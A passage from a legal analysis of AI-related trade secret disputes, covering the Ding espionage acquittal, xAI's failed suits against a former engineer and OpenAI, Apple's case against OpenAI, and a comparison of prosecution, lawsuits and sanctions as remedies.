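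The distinction is hard to apply when a government has made AI a national priority. A better data centre in Shanghai might give the state a strategic advantage even if its only customers are private companies. Chhabria did not rule that out, but prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended this result or knew it would happen. Evidence that he quoted government policy to investors would not be enough, since a founder with no interest in the government's goals might do the same to attract money.

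### The trial

The trial took 11 days in January 2026. For the prosecution, a foreign policy expert testified that AI was a priority for the Chinese government, and a computer science professor testified that Google's technology was valuable and not public. An FBI agent said that Ding had used a fake email account to pose as a Google vice-president he had listed as a reference, and had voice-changing software on his computer. This was strong evidence of dishonesty but had little to do with the Chinese government, because an engineer might also fake a reference to impress a private employer.

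The defence mostly attacked the theft charges. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled its confidential files inconsistently. Their technical expert testified that the documents would not let anyone reproduce Google's system. On the espionage charges, his lawyer Grant Fondo argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, so prosecutors were asking jurors to speculate about what he would have done with them.

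The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours. That is quick for a case in which half the counts required an additional finding about his state of mind, though the jurors may simply have found the evidence clear. In February, Ding asked the judge for an acquittal or a new trial.

### Why the dates decided the espionage counts

In mid-June Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and on 29 June he upheld all seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Zhisuan was not yet a working company for most of that time, but section 1832 requires only an intent to benefit someone other than the owner.

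The espionage counts took longer because a defendant must have the required intent or knowledge while committing the charged act. Someone who steals a document for one reason and later thinks of a worse use for it did not have that second purpose when they stole it.

Prosecutors charged Ding over acts between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. The earliest evidence Chhabria cited of Ding's interest in state bodies came from September or October 2023, at least four months after that period ended. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later plans, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

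Prosecutors relied on the December downloads to try to close the gap, because Ding was already seeking state customers by then. They gave two accounts of how the downloads fitted the charges. In May one prosecutor described the uploads and downloads as "two separate instances of the same crime". In June another called them different means of committing one crime, as part of a continuing course of conduct.

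Chhabria's first objection was that Ding had already stolen the files, so moving them from a cloud account to a laptop did not steal them again. The Act's wording is more favourable to the prosecution than this suggests, because it lists copying, duplicating and downloading a secret without authorisation as separate ways to commit the offence. His second objection was harder to answer. He did not think prosecutors had told the jury that the December downloads were themselves a theft of trade secrets, and a judge cannot uphold a verdict on a theory the jury never considered. Fondo said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

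On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He concluded that, at most, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

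Law360 reports that the judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but the prosecution's case depended on Ding having had a plan from the start. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent to help a foreign government. Someone improvising in 2022 is less likely to have known which customers he would court in late 2023.

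### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, so one figure is probably a misprint.

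Ding is appealing against his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published on 19 October. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the espionage acquittals, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that it had the right to. Prosecutors usually cannot appeal after an acquittal, but a jury had already convicted Ding of espionage, so an appeals court could restore that verdict without a second trial. Prosecutors normally have 30 days to appeal.

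### The prosecution's argument and the Chung comparison

Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that people usually plan before they act. Ding eventually tried to make Zhisuan succeed by working with the Chinese government, so a reasonable jury could find that he already had this in mind when he started copying in May 2022. Boome told the judge it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could draw that conclusion.

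This argument has some merit. Defendants rarely write down their intentions on the day they commit a crime, and juries often infer an earlier purpose from later conduct. Ding copied the designs for a whole AI supercomputer. Building one costs so much that he may well have expected some of his customers to be state bodies. Chhabria also had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour, as Graber did when she allowed inferences about Chung spanning some twenty years.

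But Chung had sent technical manuals to China in the 1980s at the request of Chinese officials, and the question was whether he still intended to help them in 2003. Someone who has already acted on a purpose may well still hold it, particularly if he is still collecting the same kind of papers. Chhabria had to infer Ding's earlier intent, in 2022, from his plans in late 2023. Plans change, especially at start-ups, and Ding's interest in state customers could have begun when Zhisuan needed business.

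Ding also had a documented private motive for the early copying. He was looking for work in China in May 2022, and Rongshu offered him a well-paid job the next month. The files would have been useful to him there whether or not the company ever dealt with the government. Chung had no comparable explanation except his unsupported claim about a book.

Chhabria's ruling is compatible with the decision in Chung's appeal because prosecutors had no record of earlier official requests to Ding. The Ninth Circuit could still disagree with Chhabria if the government has appealed, but later evidence seems too weak to prove Ding's earlier intent beyond a reasonable doubt without even one message from 2022 or early 2023 about state customers.

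### Whether a later possession charge would have worked

Prosecutors avoided a timing problem in Chung's case by charging him with possessing documents, which he kept until the day agents searched his house. They could have done the same with Ding, who still had the files in January 2024.

Prosecutors included possession in the 2025 indictment, but only for the same dates as the uploads. If they had charged the defendant with possessing the files from September 2023 to January 2024, the period would have covered the evidence involving state entities, the talent plan application and the memo. It would not have mattered that he had stolen the files earlier, because possession continues as long as a person keeps them. The case also would not have depended on whether moving files to a laptop is a new theft.

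A possession charge would have solved the timing problem, but the evidence of benefit would still have been weak. Chhabria's comments in August show he thought that even in late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from the government and did not intend to give it trade secrets. He would quite possibly have acquitted Ding of possession anyway.

The prosecution could reasonably have replied that Section 1831 does not require a defendant to act out of loyalty, and that someone who wants to be paid can also intend to benefit the customer. If Ding planned to use Google's designs to build a better supercomputer for a state university, he presumably expected the university to benefit. Chhabria himself had accepted in 2025 that an intent to serve government bodies directly could satisfy the law, although he was then considering only what prosecutors alleged.

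The result would probably have depended on how definite the plans were. A signed agreement to use the copied designs to build a machine for a named state body would be good evidence that Ding knew who would benefit. A memo listing government agencies among potential customers shows only that he hoped to sell to them. On the evidence reported from the trial, a later possession charge would have given prosecutors a respectable but not secure case, which a judge might have left to the jury. In similar cases, prosecutors should charge possession up to the date of the search as well as the original copying, and explain to the jury how the evidence of intent fits each act.

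### Jin: a military supplier was not enough

In an older case, prosecutors charged possession at the right time but still failed to prove a benefit to the state. Hanjuan Jin was a software engineer at Motorola, the American telecommunications company. While on medical leave in 2006, she sought a job at Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that developed products for the country's military.

In *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, Judge Ruben Castillo described how close the connection was. A Sun Kaisens manager gave Jin documents to review so she could say how much she could help. According to an email that came with another document, the company would discuss it with "Institute 61", a research body under military oversight. Jin saved specifications for military communications systems on her own drives, along with a paper that listed her as a chief director of a Sun Kaisens project.

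In February 2007, after buying a one-way ticket to China, she returned briefly to Motorola and downloaded thousands of its documents. She still had them when she tried to board the flight on 28 February. Prosecutors charged her with possessing three of the documents, each under both section 1831 and section 1832.

Jin gave up her right to a jury. After a trial in November 2011, Castillo convicted her of theft but acquitted her of economic espionage. She had been dealing with a military supplier for months before she took the files, so prosecutors did not face the timing problem they had in Ding's case. But they had to link Motorola's documents, and not just her future employer, to the Chinese government, because work with Sun Kaisens could be civilian. On earlier trips to China, Jin and a colleague had tested mobile phone technology with the company, and Castillo found that none of that work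 was for the military.

Castillo's decision does not bind California judges, and he was weighing the evidence himself, without a jury verdict to defer to. But his acquittal suggests that the choice of dates was not the only reason Ding's prosecutors lost, because he found the evidence insufficient even though Sun Kaisens had clearer links to the Chinese state than Zhisuan did.

### Pangang: state-owned buyers

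The DuPont pigment case is the best contrast because the buyers were state-owned. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that prosecutors alleged Chinese officials had made the pigment process a development priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew to obtain it. Between 1998 and 2011, Liew allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the state-owned Pangang Group. Although he acted for money, a jury convicted him of economic espionage. A profit motive is therefore no defence if the defendant sells the secret to an arm of the state.

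In 2012 prosecutors also charged Pangang and three subsidiaries. It was the first time they had used the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. The companies spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them with the charges, then claimed the immunity that foreign states have from American courts. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected one version of that claim because the Chinese government did not directly own a majority of the companies. The Act's definition of a foreign instrumentality covers more companies than that immunity does, so a state-backed AI company could meet the definition without being immune from prosecution.

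The trial finally began on 7 July 2026 and was due to last a month. On 13 July the Justice Department dropped the case permanently without giving a reason, and the judge agreed the same day. Sidley plausibly suggests that decades-old conduct abroad was hard to prove. But no court found the evidence insufficient, so the dismissal offers little guidance on what evidence of foreign benefit prosecutors need. It also left Liew's conviction in place.

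### A checklist for evidence of foreign benefit

A prosecutor, or a company lawyer deciding how to describe a theft to the FBI, can start with four questions. Who was going to receive the secret or the product made from it? Does a foreign government substantially own, control or sponsor that recipient? What did the engineer know about the connection? And did the engineer know or intend this while doing something prosecutors can charge?

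| Evidence | How far it shows foreign benefit |
|---|---|
| Requests from officials that the engineer answered with technical material | Strong, and may support an inference about later years, as with Chung |
| A contract with a state-owned company for the stolen technology | Strong, even if the engineer's motive was money, as with Liew |
| A plan to use the stolen files for a named state body | Strong if it dates from the charged conduct |
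| An application to a state talent plan | Useful for intent at the time of the application, but weak for copying done months before |
| A general plan to find government customers | Weak to moderate, because it may show only a hope of making sales |
| A job with a company that supplies the military | Not enough by itself, as with Jin |
| Investor presentations that cite national AI policy | Weak, because private start-ups use the same language |
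| Lies, false badge records or deleted markings | Shows that the engineer knew the conduct was wrong, but not who would benefit |
| Chinese nationality, travel to China or a private Chinese employer | No evidence of benefit to the state without something more |

Suppose a researcher at a US developer copies training code in March and takes it to a private start-up in Shenzhen. In October the start-up signs a contract to build a model for a provincial government, and the researcher adapts the code for the project. The March copying is probably only theft, unless messages from the time mention the government. But if the researcher knows about the contract, prosecutors could charge possession of the code from October onward as economic espionage. They would need the contract, evidence that the researcher had read it, and a record linking the code to the project.

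## Deciding whether the new employer is responsible

An engineer who takes a secret to a rival can rarely pay for the damage, and only the rival can build the secret into a competing product, so the former employer has good reason to sue the rival too. But the former employer has to show what the rival did and knew, or that the engineer misused the secret while working for the rival, because hiring someone who took files is not itself misappropriation.

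xAI could not do this when it sued OpenAI, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed its case twice in 2026. Apple has since made more specific allegations against OpenAI over hardware. Another judge of the same court said in October that he would probably grant Apple an injunction.

### How a hiring company becomes liable

The Defend Trade Secrets Act treats acquiring, disclosing and using a secret as separate kinds of misappropriation. An owner who proves that a rival knowingly acquired a secret does not have to prove that the rival used it, although the damages may be small without proof of use. A company can also be liable for what its employees do in the course of their work.

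| Route to liability | What the former employer must show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company asked for the secret (inducement) | Someone acting for the company encouraged the engineer to reveal information the engineer had a duty to keep secret | A recruiter's request for files, or a job offer that depended on them |
| The company received the secret | It obtained the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired it improperly | A rival's marked documents in a manager's inbox |
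| The company used the secret | It used the secret when it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from someone who took it or had a duty to protect it | The rival's code in the company's own repository |
| The company answers for its employee | The engineer misused the secret while doing the company's work | Logs of the engineer entering a former employer's settings into a training run |

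A company has "reason to know" when it is aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to the truth. If every page of a file carries a competitor's name and the word "confidential", a manager who opens it can't avoid liability by not asking questions. Managers usually get no such warning when they hear a good idea in a meeting.

A company can also learn later that it is using another company's secrets. Suppose a new hire adds a former employer's code to the company's training software, and nobody else realises where it came from. Two months later, the former employer's lawyers send a letter identifying the file. If the company keeps using the code without checking, it will be hard for it to argue that it had no reason to know the code's origin.

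Under the rule lawyers call respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit while doing its work, generally even if no manager knew about them. An engineer who copies files before leaving the old job is not yet working for the new employer, and this was a serious weakness in xAI's case.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok model. xAI later let him sell about $7 million of its shares. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that he copied its secrets to his own devices on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of the money, and resigned three days later.

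xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs, and demanded the files back. It says that Li changed the password to an important account that day and later claimed he could not remember the new one. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* adds that he allegedly deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. On 14 and 15 August he met xAI with a criminal defence lawyer present and, according to the company, admitted the theft in a handwritten note. xAI sued him on 28 August.

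If xAI has described the note accurately, it is strong evidence against Li, but it does not show that OpenAI asked for anything. The companies also give different dates for his job offer. xAI said he had accepted OpenAI's job by the time he resigned on 28 July. OpenAI said it made the offer that day and that he had accepted by 1 August. If OpenAI is right, Li copied the files three days before he had an offer, although he was in contact with its recruiter around that time.

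On 2 September Lin granted a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from generative AI work at any of xAI's competitors, including OpenAI, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. It also required him to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

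Li was already under criminal investigation. According to Beck Reed Riden's account of Li's court filings, FBI agents searched his home, car, hotel room and person the day before xAI sued. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive. Li's lawyers argued that if he told xAI where he had stored its files, prosecutors could use the answers against him. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to sit for questioning but could invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question. Because this is a civil case, xAI can ask the court to infer that any answers he withholds would have hurt him.

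Lin scheduled a hearing for December 2025 on whether to replace the temporary order with a longer one, but the hearing's outcome is unclear. The civil suit was still pending in February 2026. There appears to be no public report that prosecutors have charged Li. A criminal case against him would not depend on anything OpenAI did.

### The eight employees who left xAI

xAI sued OpenAI separately on 24 September 2025. It pointed to eight engineers and executives who had left that summer for OpenAI, or, in Li's case, had planned to. It argued that so many departures at once were part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) and Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, describe what xAI alleged about each of them.

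| Former employee | What xAI alleged | Why it did not implicate OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal cloud account | He never worked at OpenAI, and xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI requested or opened the files |
| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Copied source code and a recording of a staff meeting with Elon Musk | He said he had deleted the files before he started, and xAI had no facts showing that he used them at OpenAI |
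| A finance executive | Knew xAI's data centre secrets and took a lesser job at OpenAI | He possessed the knowledge, but xAI did not allege that he used it |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on personal devices and later shared information from them | The recipient was an unidentified third party |
| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
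| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | xAI did not say they had taken anything |

xAI's strongest evidence about OpenAI's own conduct was a set of messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One of OpenAI's recruiters had used it to contact both Li and Fraiture. The recruiter sent Li a link to a cloud storage site, and Li later uploaded the code to a different cloud account, which he had connected to ChatGPT. Four hours after he downloaded the code, the recruiter wrote "nw!" to him. xAI read this as an excited "no way!" from someone who had just gained access to Grok's code. OpenAI said that it meant "no worries" and that the link had led to a packet about employee benefits.

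Lin found that even on xAI's reading, the message did not show that the recruiter or OpenAI had requested or opened the files, so she did not have to decide which reading was right. The finance executive had sworn at xAI when it asked whether his new job overlapped with his old one, but Lin gave this little weight because people can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons.

### The first dismissal

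Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 because xAI had alleged almost nothing about what OpenAI itself had done. In her view, xAI might instead have claims against "a couple of its former employees".

xAI had in fact accused OpenAI directly. Beck Reed Riden describes an amended complaint, filed in October 2025, in which xAI claimed that OpenAI encouraged the new hires to disclose or recreate its secrets and had built its methods into OpenAI's own systems. But a judge considering an early dismissal need not accept conclusions without facts behind them. "OpenAI used our code" is a conclusion. A claim that an OpenAI engineer copied a named file into the company's repository on a particular day would be a fact, and xAI offered nothing of that kind.

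Lin also worried that if a company were liable for what a new employee did before starting, even with no sign that the information was ever used, it would risk a lawsuit whenever it hired someone who had kept old files. This limit on liability is sensible in an industry where people often change jobs, and it matches California's rule against treating a similar new job as proof of misuse. But it also makes it harder to sue a rival that secretly uses stolen code.

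xAI had partly created its own difficulty. The restraining order protected its code by keeping Li out of OpenAI, but it also meant that Li could not have used the code in a job there. Beck Reed Riden therefore warns that an early win against an employee can weaken a later claim against the new employer. Even so, xAI was probably right to seek the order, because stopping a secret from spreading is usually worth more than a claim for damages afterwards.

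Lin gave xAI until 17 March to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" its former employees. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin refused on 9 March because xAI should have investigated before it sued. Even if the evidence was on OpenAI's servers, xAI had another way to look for some of what it needed, because Lin had let it start seeking evidence from third parties in its case against Li the previous September.

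### Why asking about past work was not inducement

xAI's last version of the complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Next Web (2026) reported xAI's theory that OpenAI was seeking secrets connected with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. This was a better claim than the earlier ones in one respect, because the interview was something OpenAI itself had arranged.

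On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time permanently, saying another attempt would be "futile". MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had equated asking about a candidate's experience with encouraging the candidate to reveal secrets. She wrote that discussing previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process". She also found no facts showing that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

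The two findings rule out different claims. xAI could not show inducement because OpenAI had not asked for anything secret. Even if Li had volunteered a secret, OpenAI would have been liable for receiving it only if it knew or should have realised that the information was secret.

A candidate can usually talk about past work without breaking a promise of confidentiality. If an interviewer asks how to tell that a training run is going wrong, an experienced researcher could answer from general skill. But a truthful answer to "What data mixture did xAI use for Grok 4?" would reveal something xAI had kept private. An interviewer who asks an open question, such as "What was the hardest problem you solved last year?", has asked for nothing improper, and the candidate has to decide what to leave out. But if the candidate then shows a slide marked as the old employer's property, interviewers who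 keep taking notes have reason to know they are receiving a secret.

A rival could abuse this by asking only general questions and hoping that candidates say too much. Lin's ruling does not excuse a company that does so deliberately, but the former employer needs evidence of the plan. After the first dismissal, Beck Reed Riden suggested that xAI would need something like a recruiter's explicit instruction to bring confidential material, a job that depended on delivering it, or signs that OpenAI's products or systems contained xAI's information. A message telling interviewers to find out how Grok 4 worked would probably have been enough to prevent dismissal.

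OpenAI had also argued that xAI sued in bad faith, which under federal law can entitle a defendant to its legal fees. Losing is not enough to prove bad faith. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit reversed one such fee award against a trade secret owner whose claims had no merit, because nothing showed that the owner had an improper motive.

Lin's dismissal bars xAI from bringing the same claims again. If prosecutors convicted Li, the verdict would help establish the theft but not show what OpenAI knew. xAI could ask Lin to reopen the case because of new evidence, but normally only within a year of the judgment.

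### Apple's allegations against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, less than a month after Lin's final ruling, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. The case is about consumer devices, not AI models, but it raises the same question of whether the hiring company is responsible. No court has yet decided whether Apple's allegations are true.

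JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* summarises Apple's complaint. Liu, an engineer, left Apple after eight years and joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a company laptop and later discovered that a security flaw still let him into Apple's network storage. He allegedly wrote to a former colleague, "LOL, I found out I can access the ...". Apple says that he then downloaded dozens of files, including engineering data and information about unreleased products, and that one collection ran to more than 1,000 pages.

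Tan spent 24 years at Apple, where he led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he used its internal project names when interviewing its employees, and that candidates were asked to bring "actual parts", prototypes and design materials to "show and tell" sessions. The parts allegedly included batteries and main logic boards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) also reports an allegation that Tan and Liu taught new OpenAI recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple.

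Apple's claims avoid the main weaknesses in xAI's case. Li copied xAI's files before he could start at OpenAI, whereas Liu allegedly downloaded Apple's files after joining. Tan's job included interviewing candidates for OpenAI's hardware team, so OpenAI would probably be responsible for anything unlawful he did in those interviews. Apple also alleges that OpenAI asked for particular objects, not just descriptions of past work.

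The new employer's responsibility depends heavily on what the candidates brought. Anyone can buy an iPhone, take out the battery and study it, so a request for parts from products on sale would not be a request for secrets, but a request for a prototype of an unreleased phone would be. The project names are weaker evidence because Tan might have remembered them, but they could show that he was asking about particular confidential projects.

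In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California, but that if they took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI". Apple's case would be strongest if OpenAI used the documents, though the Act does not always require use. If OpenAI persuaded candidates to bring secret prototypes to an interview, it could be liable for acquiring those secrets even if it never built anything from them.

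### OpenAI's reply and the rulings so far

OpenAI denies the allegations. It says Apple is trying to stop people from leaving for a competitor and is presenting "ordinary job interviews" as misappropriation, much as Lin found that xAI had done. It also says its devices are new designs and that it has "no need or desire" for Apple's secrets in making them. Judge Edward Davila, who is hearing the case in San Jose, does not have to follow Lin's decision, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

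Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). On 13 October Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and allowed Apple to question three individuals, as well as representatives of OpenAI and io Products. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken". xAI's case against OpenAI never reached this stage.

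The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device and repository that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would look only at a small number of employees. He said OpenAI had just a few "bad apples", not 400, and knew who they were.

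Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The promise is not an admission, since a company with none of Apple's secrets loses little by making it, though a company that has them may also prefer it to a court order. The device copies may matter more, because they preserve evidence of who opened which files.

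Just before the hearing, OpenAI also accused a former employee, who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and then back to Apple, of sending more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts and presenting OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for this and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the case. The presentation, if it happened, would be better evidence of what Apple knew than the files in personal accounts. If OpenAI brings a counterclaim, each company will have to defend its own hiring while attacking the other's.

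On 28 October, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had to give Apple details of its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools. Davila had not ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case by the mid-October hearing, and it is unclear whether he has since issued the injunction. An injunction would mean only that he found Apple likely to succeed, and a jury could still disagree.

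### Working for a rival before leaving

A different problem arises when an employee starts working for a competitor before leaving, as Scale AI alleges one of its managers did. Scale, which labels data for AI developers, sued the rival data supplier Mercor and its own former manager, Eugene Ling, in September 2025. According to Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets*, Scale alleges that Ling met Mercor's chief executive and then, while still at Scale, downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive. He also allegedly contacted one of Scale's largest customers on Mercor's behalf and arranged calls to pitch Mercor's services.

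If Mercor's managers knew that Ling was pitching for them, Scale can argue that he was already acting for Mercor when he misused Scale's information. Mercor could not then respond, as OpenAI did about its recruits, that everything happened before he joined. But Scale would still have to show that Ling used Scale's documents in the pitch and didn't just rely on knowing the customer.

Ling said he had never used the files. Mercor said that Ling had told it about them and that it had never opened the Drive. It also said that, before Scale sued, it had offered to have Ling destroy the files. Scale objected that this would destroy evidence. Mercor's prompt offer supports its claim that it did not want the files, though Scale was right to want a copy preserved. Once Mercor knew about the files, it could no longer claim that any later use of them was innocent.

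### The evidence against Boeing

Lockheed had much stronger evidence against Boeing than xAI had against OpenAI. William Erskine allegedly promised Kenneth Branch a job in return for Lockheed's proposal, which would be a clear case of inducement. Papers found in the two men's work spaces also showed that Lockheed's information had reached Boeing.

| Question | Boeing and Lockheed | xAI v. OpenAI | Apple v. OpenAI |
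|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company ask for secrets? | Alleged promise of a job in return for the proposal | It asked Li about his past work | Alleged requests for parts and prototypes |
| Did secrets reach the company? | Yes, Boeing had thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents | No specific facts alleged | Alleged; OpenAI denies misappropriation |
| Who was involved? | Members of the bid team and, allegedly, managers | A recruiter and interviewers, with no sign that they knew of any secrets | OpenAI's hardware chief, according to Apple |
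| Did the company use them? | Matthew Jew said he had turned Lockheed's data into cost comparisons | No specific facts alleged | Alleged, for devices still in development |
| What happened? | Boeing paid the government; Lockheed dropped its suit | Lin dismissed the case permanently | Undecided |

Much of this evidence took years to emerge. If Lockheed had sued in June 1999, when Boeing admitted to only two documents, its case might have looked almost as weak as xAI's. But Lockheed would still have had Steve Griffin's report of the alleged bargain, which described what someone inside Boeing had done to get the documents. xAI had no such witness. Its failure therefore shows that it could not give specific reasons for thinking OpenAI had received its secrets, but does not prove that OpenAI never received any.

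The dispute between Waymo and Uber falls between the rocket case and the AI cases, both in time and in the kind of knowledge involved. Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking confidential technology before founding a start-up that Uber bought. Because Uber bought a whole company, its managers had more opportunity to find out what the founder had brought with him than they would have had with an ordinary recruit. The companies settled during the trial in 2018, before the jury decided whether Uber was responsible.

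Apple's allegations are closer to the Boeing evidence than xAI's were, because they include requests by the hiring company and conduct by a senior manager. But Lockheed could show that its own papers were in Boeing's offices, while Apple still has to prove that its secrets reached OpenAI. That proof would be in the device copies and hiring records that Davila's court is now dealing with.

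## Choosing between prosecution, a lawsuit and other penalties

A developer that knows what it lost and who has it can ask a judge for an emergency order, sue for damages or report the theft to the FBI. The government can prosecute, stop buying from a company that benefited, or impose sanctions on beneficiaries abroad. Several of these can happen at once. In the dispute over xAI's code, FBI agents searched Xuechen Li's home, and xAI sued Li and then OpenAI, all within a month.

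### Five responses compared

| Response | Speed | Standard of proof | Who controls it | Risk of exposing the secret | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | Days | The owner will probably win, and delay would cause harm that money can't repair | The owner | Low to moderate | The files, and time |
| Civil damages | Usually years | More likely than not | The owner | High | The owner's losses and the rival's gains, or a royalty |
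| Criminal prosecution | Often two years or more to a verdict | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prosecutors | Moderate to high | Restitution for the owner; prison and fines for the offender |
| Suspension from government contracts | Immediate once an agency acts | Adequate evidence of misconduct | The agency | Low | Nothing directly, though the owner may gain the lost work |
| Sanctions | Months or years | A government finding, with no trial | The State and Treasury Departments | Low | Nothing for the owner |

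An emergency court order is the best first step when the owner knows who has the files and the files have probably not spread. Judge Rita Lin restrained Li five days after xAI sued him. A longer-lasting injunction takes more time to get because the other side can gather evidence and reply. Apple asked for one against OpenAI in early August 2026, and the judge was still considering it in mid-October.

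Damages are the only response designed to repay the owner in full, but they are slow and uncertain. Comet Technologies, for example, lost its $40 million award on appeal. A claim for damages also forces the owner to explain the secret. Judges usually limit the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts, and may close the courtroom for part of a trial. These measures work well for 10,000 pages of chip designs but less well for a training method short enough to memorize, because an expert can't forget the method and may advise another AI company the next year.

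A company that reports a theft to the FBI gets the help of investigators who can search a house and seize phones, but prosecutors then decide whom to charge, with what and when, and the company can't withdraw the case if it settles with the engineer. Prosecutors must also disclose evidence that helps the defence, which may bring the company's own security failures into court. The Economic Espionage Act requires judges to protect secrets during a prosecution, but jurors still have to hear enough to decide whether the information was secret.

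A criminal case can also slow a civil one. Li was able to refuse to answer some of xAI's questions because his answers might have incriminated him. And California's professional rules forbid a company's lawyers to threaten criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

Criminal cases rarely recover the cost of developing the secret. The court ordered Ding to pay Google nearly $190,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of designing an AI supercomputer. An engineer could never pay a civil judgment of, say, $100 million, so the new employer is usually the better target for a lawsuit. Going to the FBI is more useful than suing when that employer is abroad or the engineer is about to leave the country.

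| Case | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing and Lockheed | Suspension, loss of launches, government claims | Boeing lost seven launches and paid $615 million, which also settled a separate scandal; Lockheed dropped its suit |
| Chung | Prosecution | Convicted of economic espionage; 15 years and eight months |
| Jin | Prosecution | Convicted of theft, acquitted of economic espionage |
| Pangang | Prosecution | The government dropped the case in 2026, 14 years after charging the companies |
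| Ding | Prosecution, then sanctions on others | Theft convictions upheld, espionage convictions overturned; a year less a day |
| xAI v. Li | Emergency order | Granted in five days; OpenAI withdrew its job offer |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Civil damages | Dismissed twice, the second time permanently |
| Comet v. XP Power | Civil damages | Award set aside; new trial on three secrets |
| Zunum v. Boeing | Civil damages | Appeals court restored a $72 million verdict |
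| Apple v. OpenAI | Injunction and damages | Undecided; the judge ordered early disclosure of evidence |

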